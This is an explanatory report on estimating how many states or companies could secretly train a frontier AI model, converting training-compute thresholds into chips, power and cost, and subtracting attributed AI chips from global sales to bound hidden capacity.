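# Estimating how many actors could secretly train a frontier AI model

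## What is being counted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training one takes so much computing equipment, electricity and money that few organisations are publicly known to have done it. Governments and researchers would like to know how many other states, companies or groups could train such a model, or are training one, without outsiders knowing. Secret programmes cannot be counted directly, so analysts estimate the number from what a programme would need and the traces it would leave. Their estimates are ranges that rely a good deal on judgement.

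The range also depends on what one counts. The same evidence gives different numbers for actors, data centres and models, and "secret" can describe anything from a hidden military project to a famous company's unannounced next product.

### Training runs and their units

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which the model works through a very large set of examples and an algorithm corrects the weights after each mistake. A training run is this process carried out once, from the first correction to the finished weights. Developers usually then adjust the model in further rounds, called post-training,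 so where a run ends is partly a matter of convention. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest runs use more than 10^26. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than longer ones but faster to process. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 1,600 years to reach 10^26, so developers spread the work over many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months.

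Those chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, which is the main reason they sit together in data centres. Most of them go into servers, often eight H100s to a machine, and fast cables and switches join the servers into a cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, calls this networking equipment vitally important. A big cluster also needs a large power supply and enough cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

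AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, or H100e. A chip with twice the H100's peak 8-bit speed counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled in 2025 while its H100-equivalents more than quadrupled. The H100-equivalents grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. H100-equivalents measure the capacity to do computation, and FLOP measure the amount done. A small stock of chips can therefore do as much computation as a larger one by running for longer, but if training takes too long, the model will be out of date before it is finished.

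The conversion is crude because it uses peak specifications, and real performance can differ, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns. It also ignores whether anyone has connected the chips, so 10,000 H100s still in crates count as 10,000 H100e even though they cannot train a model.

"Frontier-scale" also needs a definition, because a count of actors is close to meaningless without one. Two definitions are in use: a relative one, about as much computation as the largest models of the day, and a fixed threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Outside estimates reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) indicated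 that only a few models had crossed it by October 2025, and that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had not. As chips get cheaper, more actors can reach a fixed threshold every year, whereas a relative threshold rises with the largest models and keeps the group small.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Most people have in mind the *unknown actor*, meaning a state body, company or other group that no outsider connects with frontier training. Finding one adds a name to the list of actors. This kind of secret is also the hardest to keep, because the actor has to hide its money, chips, buildings and staff all at once.

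A *known actor with hidden capacity* is known to train models, but outsiders do not know how much equipment it has. There may be no bad intent, only figures that are not public. Epoch AI, for example, has little information on the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's internal frontier efforts, but thinks both could have a lot of computing power, given the size of the parent companies. A government that ran an undeclared data centre alongside its declared ones would also belong in this category. Discovering such capacity does not add an actor to the count, though it may move one from the second rank to the first.

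Another category is the *known developer with an undisclosed run*, and such runs are ordinary commercial practice. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography. "While testing unreleased models", researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement shows that two leading developers had working models the public could not use, but it reveals almost nothing about the models' training. It does not name the models or give their size, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

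Timetables are just as private. Outsiders know that Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to write about it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

If undisclosed runs counted as secret programmes, every leading laboratory would probably qualify for much of the year, and the estimate would roughly reproduce the list of well-known AI companies. That would be useless for most purposes, but less so for a negotiator who wants to cap the size of training runs and is therefore concerned about unannounced runs at those companies.

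Researchers who study how to police AI agreements draw similar lines. Baker and colleagues distinguish unaccounted-for use of known data centres from hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips that add up to a large one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists mechanisms for finding covert projects separately from those for watching declared organisations and declared chips. The distinction matters in practice because detecting each kind of activity requires different evidence. A satellite image may expose an unreported building, but it will not show that an operator is running an undisclosed job in a known one.

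### Actors, clusters and models

Physical evidence mostly bears on whether an actor could train a frontier model, rather than whether it is training one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) accordingly analyses AI treaties by asking where enough capacity exists to break an agreement, whether or not anybody is breaking it. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest served recommendation systems, smaller language models, image and video generators and much else. Most of the organisations using that remainder have no secret frontier programme, but some of them could start one. The number of actors able to train a frontier model is thus an upper limit on the number doing so, and possibly far above it. The number of able actors can also rise without anyone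 buying more chips, because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time.

An actor is whoever decides on a training run and pays for it. SB 53 similarly defines a frontier developer as an entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. The actor may not own the data centre it uses. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trained its own models at Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, so the actor changed even though the chips stayed in place. One actor may also use many clusters, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from several cloud companies. An analyst who counted an unexplained cluster as one more actor could therefore overcount or undercount.

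The number of models is no better as a proxy for the number of actors. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Forecasts of how many models will pass a given threshold are therefore a poor guide to how many organisations will have made them.

Dividing a stock of chips by the needs of one laboratory can also give the wrong number of actors. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips by January 2026, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, equates to roughly one laboratory the size of OpenAI. Those chips could supply one very large programme, several smaller ones, or none if they were spread thinly across firms that never pooled them.

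### The developers everyone knows about

Any secret actors would add to a public baseline that is itself slightly uncertain. Its core in late 2026 is the five companies whose computing power Epoch AI estimates: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Each had access to between half a million and a few million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Microsoft and Amazon are the doubtful American cases because figures for them are lacking.

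Chinese developers are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Tencent and ByteDance among its examples of general-purpose AI. The best Chinese models are not far behind American ones in quality. Amodei, in the passage on the delay, puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on a cyber-capability index in October 2026, was at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. But a model can come close to the frontier in quality with much less computation, as DeepSeek's did in 2025, and a threshold in FLOP would then exclude its developer.

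The baseline is five on a strict reading, seven with Microsoft and Amazon, and thirteen with the six Chinese companies as well. A low enough threshold would also include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and LG in South Korea. The meaning of an estimate such as "two more" depends on which baseline is used.

### Who needs the number

Export-control officials decide which chips may go where. According to the Institute for Progress, a January 2026 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security allows case-by-case sales to China of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. If officials underestimate how many programmes such chips could supply, they may license sales to a programme they would have wanted to stop, and they cannot easily get the chips back. If they overestimate, they block harmless uses and cost American companies revenue. Baker and colleagues list both of these effects among the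 drawbacks of sweeping controls.

States may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that others are doing the same, because a state that holds back alone could fall behind. If treaty negotiators underestimate the number of hidden programmes, their agreement will restrict the honest parties but not a secret competitor. Overestimating can lead them to abandon an agreement that would have held, or to demand inspections that no government will accept.

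Forecasters need to know who is developing frontier AI before they can predict how fast it will advance or what would slow it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and concludes that how each of them builds it matters enormously. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international deal is probably necessary. Both arguments depend on how many actors there are. A slowdown among the known developers would gain less time than forecast if a programme had been overlooked, and counting competitors that don't exist would make any slowdown look futile and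 give everyone a reason to hurry.

### The order of the estimate

An analyst first sets the threshold, which specifies how large a training run must be and how long it may take, because every later quantity depends on it. The threshold determines the chips, power and money that one programme needs. The analyst then divides the number of chips that could be available to secret programmes by the number that one programme needs. The result is the resource ceiling, the largest number of secret programmes that the chip supply could support. The ceiling is probably far higher than the actual number, because it assumes that secret programmes are using all of the chips available to them.

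The analyst next searches for the programmes themselves. They need sites with enough electricity and cooling, and specialists who know how to run large training jobs, so the analyst looks for these and for the paperwork that both leave behind. Finding nothing is informative only to the extent that the search would have found a programme if there were one. The analyst must therefore estimate the detection probability, which is the chance that a programme of a given size would have been noticed by a given date if it existed. Past secret programmes, such as those to build nuclear weapons, offer some guide. Finally, the analyst combines the ceiling, the search results and the detection probability into a range, stated for one threshold and one kind of secrecy at a time.

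## Converting a training run into chips, power and money

A threshold in FLOP has to become equipment before anyone can look for it. The analyst divides the size of the run by the work one chip can do in the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below one because chips spend part of a run waiting for data and for one another. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40%; assuming 35% is slightly more cautious.

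Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's peak speed as 3.958 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips values set to zero. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centres, halves it to 1.979 × 10^15 because most frontier runs appear to use 8-bit numbers without the shortcut. An analyst who uses the larger figure will estimate only half the chips a run needs.

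Suppose a run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. One H100 at 35% utilisation performs about 6 × 10^21 operations in that time, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 17,000 H100s.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. That is low for a whole facility. Berg and Ho put the draw of an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip before any cooling. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, then 20% for cooling and losses at the biggest cloud companies or 40% elsewhere. With those overheads, a chip needs 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts.

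In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and the rest for land, buildings and power equipment. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. An H100 with its share of the site therefore costs between $39,000 and $55,000, depending on the power figure used.

| Size of run | H100s for 100 days | Facility power at 1.3 kW a chip | Facility power with all overheads | Cost to build |
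|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,700 | 2 MW | 3 MW | $65–90 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 17,000 | 22 MW | 29–34 MW | $650–920 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 170,000 | 220 MW | 290–340 MW | $6.5–9.2 billion |

The ratios are consistent with estimates for a real site. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. That is 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At 35% utilisation, the site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days.

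The smallest run in the table would draw much less than the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellite searches start to work. The last column also overstates the financial barrier, because the equipment outlasts the run. If the owner writes it off over four years, as Berg and Ho do with chips, 100 days account for about 7% of the price. A run of 10^26 FLOP then costs roughly $45–60 million, plus electricity, staff and, if the equipment is rented, the owner's profit. Many governments and quite a few companies could pay that without the expense standing out in their accounts.

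### What moves the answer

Numerical precision matters most in this conversion. An H100 works half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so a developer needs 33,000 chips for 10^26 FLOP when training in 16-bit, compared with 17,000 in 8-bit. The difference is larger on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

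An actor with fewer chips can train for longer. The same run takes 8,400 H100s over 200 days, and an actor with 5,000 could finish it in eleven months. Known developers have also lengthened their runs, and Epoch AI estimates that this accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

The chips also do not have to be in one building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to train this way. Four such groups would be enough for 10^26 FLOP if the links between them did not slow the work. If utilisation fell to 20%, the actor would need six groups.

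Newer chips use less electricity for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity and 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Power per H100-equivalent therefore fell from 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1. The cost of AI chips per watt stayed almost flat, so the cost of computation fell by roughly the same proportion. An actor limited to older chips by export controls misses much of this gain.

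These choices compound. A 10^26 FLOP training run takes 47,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, 25% utilisation and 100 days, but only 7,300 with 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and 200 days. Estimates of how many programmes a stock of chips could support can therefore vary sixfold, even when the size of the stock is known.

### How large the largest runs are

AI companies know exactly how much computation they used to train each model but seldom publish the figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that they could publish it immediately. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and its training data. When a developer discloses none of these, Epoch AI infers the computation from benchmark scores. For models whose true figure is known, these benchmark-based estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on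 average, and by as much as five.

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which 3,500 H100s could perform in 100 days. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Doing that in 100 days would require 84,000 H100s and between 110 and 170 megawatts of power.

According to the same summary, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have been near 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The little that developers have disclosed suggests smaller runs. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, had written about the company's training compute in early December. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including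 some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them far less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that this included post-training. An actor with 17,000 H100s could therefore have trained any one of these models in a little over three months.

Nesov thinks that the strongest Claude models, the Fable series, are probably exceptions that took more compute, and guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. For the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January, Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, down from an earlier 6 × 10^27. Both current guesses assume 16-bit numbers, so they correspond to about 100,000 and 500,000 H100s running for 100 days. These are one outsider's inferences, and the fourfold revision suggests how uncertain outside estimates of these runs are.

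Training compute can also fall from one frontier model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. For late 2026, a sensible working range for "frontier-scale" is 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, which would take 17,000 to 170,000 H100s.

A government that spent without restraint could go far beyond it. Berg and Ho consider an American project that spends the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year. They find that it could acquire the equivalent of 27 million H100s and complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, if it could also secure 7.4 gigawatts of power.

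### What the final run leaves out

All these figures cover one successful run, but a developer does a great deal of computing before it. Developers use small trial runs to find the best data mix and design, and larger ones to check that the recipe still works as the model grows. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more of its research computing in 2024 on these experiments than on final training runs.

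Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. In reinforcement learning, the main part of post-training, a model attempts huge numbers of problems and the developer's software rewards the successes. Generating these attempts takes a lot of computation and uses chips inefficiently, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Published FLOP figures don't always include this work, which is why McCandlish's clarification mattered.

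Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is well over a hundred times the cost of using the equipment for a 10^26 run for 100 days. Much of the money went on serving customers, which a secret programme doesn't have, so dividing the chip supply by the whole fleet of a company like Anthropic would undercount the secret programmes that supply could support.

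Dividing by the final run alone errs in the opposite direction. If experiments take more than half of research computing, as at OpenAI, a programme that develops its own recipe needs at least twice the FLOP of its final run. It can do the extra work beforehand on the same chips, which takes longer, or at the same time on additional chips. A programme that copies a published or stolen recipe can skip many of the experiments, so it may need little more than the FLOP of its final run. For a programme that develops its own recipe, two to three times the final run seems a reasonable allowance, though nobody has measured such a programme.

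### Fixed and moving thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed fixed training-compute thresholds, and a threshold that moves with the largest training run, up to 2028. They expected the total computation available for AI to grow about 4.1 times a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed supply forecast, and 6.3, from the historical record, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assigned 40% of the total computation to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

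Kumar and Manning then divided the training computation among models. They assumed that the largest run of each year used between 5% and 50% of that year's total, and they spread the total over models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training computation. The simulation drew models at random until the computation allotted to each size class was used up, and they ran it a thousand times.

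The forecast for the end of 2028 was 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26, with 90% confidence. By contrast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stayed nearly constant, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 in each year from 2025 to 2028 and a range of 6 to 35. This is partly because the forecast assumes that computation is allocated in fixed proportions to the largest run.

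The method's 90% ranges for 2020 to 2023 contained every actual count, but this is a weak test because the method was fitted to data from those years. Later counts are a better test, and so far they fit the forecast. The method forecast 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had listed 33, plus another 22 that it could not rule out.

The forecast of 3 to 11 models above 10^26 by the end of 2025, and 12 to 38 by the end of 2026, looks high. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains two numerical estimates above that threshold, for Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. No outsider can make a full count for 2026, but McCandlish's statement rules out most of that year's Claude models, so the lower half of the range now seems more likely. The rival projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also looks high.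 It was about 30 models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made nineteen of the models. Another of the developers was Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a count that includes only well-known AI companies could miss some actors.

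Both projections also exclude secret models by design, since they extrapolate from a database of announced models. In Kumar and Manning's scheme, the computation for a hidden run would be counted in the 60 or 70% that they set aside for other uses. They come closest to counting actors when they remark on the largest run's share of training computation. If that run uses half, at most two developers can train at that scale; if it uses 5%, up to twenty can.

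For a count of secret programmes, a fixed compute threshold suits someone worried about a danger that appears at a particular level of ability. A threshold set relative to the largest run is more suitable if the worry is being overtaken, but it requires knowing how large that run is. If the largest run is Grok 4's, a tenth of it is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 8,400 H100s. If somebody has secretly completed a run ten times larger, the threshold rises to 84,000 H100s and most of the candidates no longer qualify.

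OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based instead on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Such a limit would automatically allow less computation as methods improved, because a better method reaches the same loss with less computation. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Loss is little help in finding hidden actors, because a power line or a shipment of chips can hint at a training run's FLOP but does not reveal its loss.

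### Doing the same with less

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. This algorithmic progress includes better model designs, cleaner data and improved training procedures. *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that it may account for 60 to 80% of recent progress in AI.

The yearly rate of this improvement is hard to estimate because models outgrow most benchmarks within months or a few years. To compare models over longer periods, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had to combine many tests into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Nesov guesses that the pretraining improvements of 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. The number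 of H100s needed for a 100-day run would fall from 17,000 to 5,600 and then to 1,900.

Individual results can be much larger. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company, a small American developer, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting text with about a fiftieth of the computation. The reduction ranged from 45-fold to 127-fold, depending on the kind of text. The run used about half as much computation as GPT-3's in 2020 and cost around $500,000. On the scale used above, it would have needed fewer than thirty H100s for 100 days. The fiftyfold figure compares two training recipes, though, and is not a yearly rate of improvement. Matching another model at predicting text also does not guarantee equal skill after post-training.

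Another reason to distrust a single rate is that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP. A small secret programme would therefore gain less than the headline rate suggests. It would also gain nothing from methods that the leading companies keep secret, unless it stole them or its own staff rediscovered them.

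Distillation can reduce some of these requirements. The developer has a strong existing model answer many questions, then trains a new model on the answers. The new model gets worked solutions that the old one may have needed long reinforcement learning to find, and its FLOP total excludes the FLOP spent on the old one. Leading developers may do this too. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. There is no general rate for the compute saved, because it depends on how good the existing model is and how freely the developer can query it. A distilled model also tends to remain weaker than the model it learned from, so distillation is more useful for catching up with the frontier than for passing it.

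Within hours of McCandlish's statement, people disagreed about how much all this helps a secret programme. backslashN called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them, but smaller, unwatched clusters might soon be enough, or might be already. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a newcomer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, or 33,000 H100s for 100 days in the 16-bit training that Nesov assumes.

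## Accounting for the world's AI chips

Nobody can survey hidden chips, so analysts estimate how many AI chips are available to secret programmes by subtracting the chips whose owners they can name from the total that vendors have sold.

### Counting the chips sold

Vendors rarely say how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, reports its income from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits that income among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by its average price.

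In the year to January 2025, for example, this income was $102.3 billion. About $11 billion of it came from Nvidia's new Blackwell chips and roughly 13% from the H20, a much weaker chip designed for China. That leaves about $78 billion for the Hopper generation's H100 and the similar H200. At an average price of about $28,000, Nvidia's sales of these two chips come to about 2.8 million.

The price is the least reliable input to this calculation. Reported prices for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the chip alone and others are for its share of a complete server. Epoch AI therefore gives each uncertain input a range, repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results.

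Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated these shipments at 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the model's total was roughly 850,000 H100e, or 7%, lower than Huang's. Huang gave round numbers, so rounding may explain part of the gap.

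Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which oversees their production. Epoch AI estimates what Google paid Broadcom (about $12 billion in 2025) and the price of each chip, which it calculates from the cost of the chip's parts and Broadcom's profit margin. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's TPUs came to almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

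Chip estimates made without a company's own figures can be badly wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, mainly by extrapolating from two large data centres. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

### Why few chips escape the count

An unmonitored manufacturer could supply AI chips that the count would miss, but very few companies can make them. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the data. Advanced packaging joins the two with thousands of very fine connections. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed for the finest circuits.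 Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today because such factories are so large and complex.

These bottlenecks also provide a check on estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much advanced logic, packaging and memory the leading chip designers use. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) explains how to convert chip sales into quantities of these components and compare them with the world's supply. If the estimated sales required more memory than manufacturers produced, the estimate would be too high. A large unexplained surplus of components would suggest that someone was making uncounted chips.

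Even if we know how much the factories produce, we may not know where it all goes. Investigators who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found logic made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both.

The count also has known gaps. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI leaves out chips made by Microsoft and Meta because there are far fewer of them. The data also exclude Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

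### Assigning chips to owners

Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), the companies with the most data centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total.

Epoch AI can easily assign TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company does not publish sales by customer, though it told investors that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI divides such totals among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre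 revenue at 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller fraction of its fast-growing budget on Nvidia. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

Smaller owners sometimes disclose more. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips), told the US securities regulator that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From this and later power figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e a year later (interval 811,000 to 866,000). The estimate for the chips CoreWeave had running implied 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion it reported. Epoch AI based its xAI estimate on the capacity of xAI's two big data centres, about 550,000 H100e.

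The remaining chips fall into a category called "Other". According to Epoch AI, it contains companies that buy chips for their own use, dozens of smaller neoclouds, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. It also includes much of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. Sovereign AI projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Nvidia says the main customers for them are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

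Developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, hardly appear in these data.

### From unattributed chips to a ceiling

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to ask how much capacity could be hidden. They trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to named companies. They attribute another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and the remaining 3.36 million to other owners.

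The figures that the paper calls chips are H100-equivalents (H100e). The hyperscalers hold 71% of the 20.2 million H100e, or 14.3 million, and adding CoreWeave and xAI gives 15.7 million. The Chinese figure cannot be a count of physical chips either, because Huawei alone made about 1.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The unit matters to anyone looking for the hardware, because a run of 10^26 FLOP that needs 17,000 H100s could use fewer than 7,000 Blackwells instead.

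The owners of the 4.5 million H100e outside the named companies include many ordinary businesses that an analyst could identify with more work. Tesla, for instance, has said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They do not derive that figure, and elsewhere in the paper they give a wider range, from hundreds of thousands to millions.

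Dividing each stock by what one run needs gives the resource ceiling:

| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100e | Runs of 10^26 FLOP | Runs of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the named companies | 4.5 million | 265 | 26 |
| Of these, Chinese owners | 1.12 million | 66 | 7 |
| Of these, all others | 3.36 million | 198 | 20 |
| Unaccounted for (rough) | 1 million | 59 | 6 |

These figures assume that the runs take place at the same time and last 100 days each. If each programme needs two to three times as many chips to allow for experiments, the million unaccounted-for H100e could supply 20 to 30 programmes at 10^26 FLOP, or two or three at 10^27. If only 300,000 H100e were truly unaccounted for, they could supply at most 17 final runs at 10^26 FLOP, or one at 10^27.

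Koopmanschap and Barten instead use the million as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A single programme with the full million could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, twelve times as much as the training run for Grok 4. The chip count is therefore consistent with either dozens of small secret programmes or one that is larger than anything known.

These ceilings are very loose, because the division assumes that every leftover chip sits in a cluster of exactly the right size, with fast networking, and that its owner is hiding a training run. Thousands of these chips serve a neocloud's customers, others are used for self-driving cars or scientific simulations, and many organisations have only a few hundred each. An actor assembling 17,000 H100s from buyers like these would have to acquire chips from a great many of them without anybody talking about it. Even a neocloud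 that already has enough chips in one place would lose the income from them if it diverted them to a secret project.

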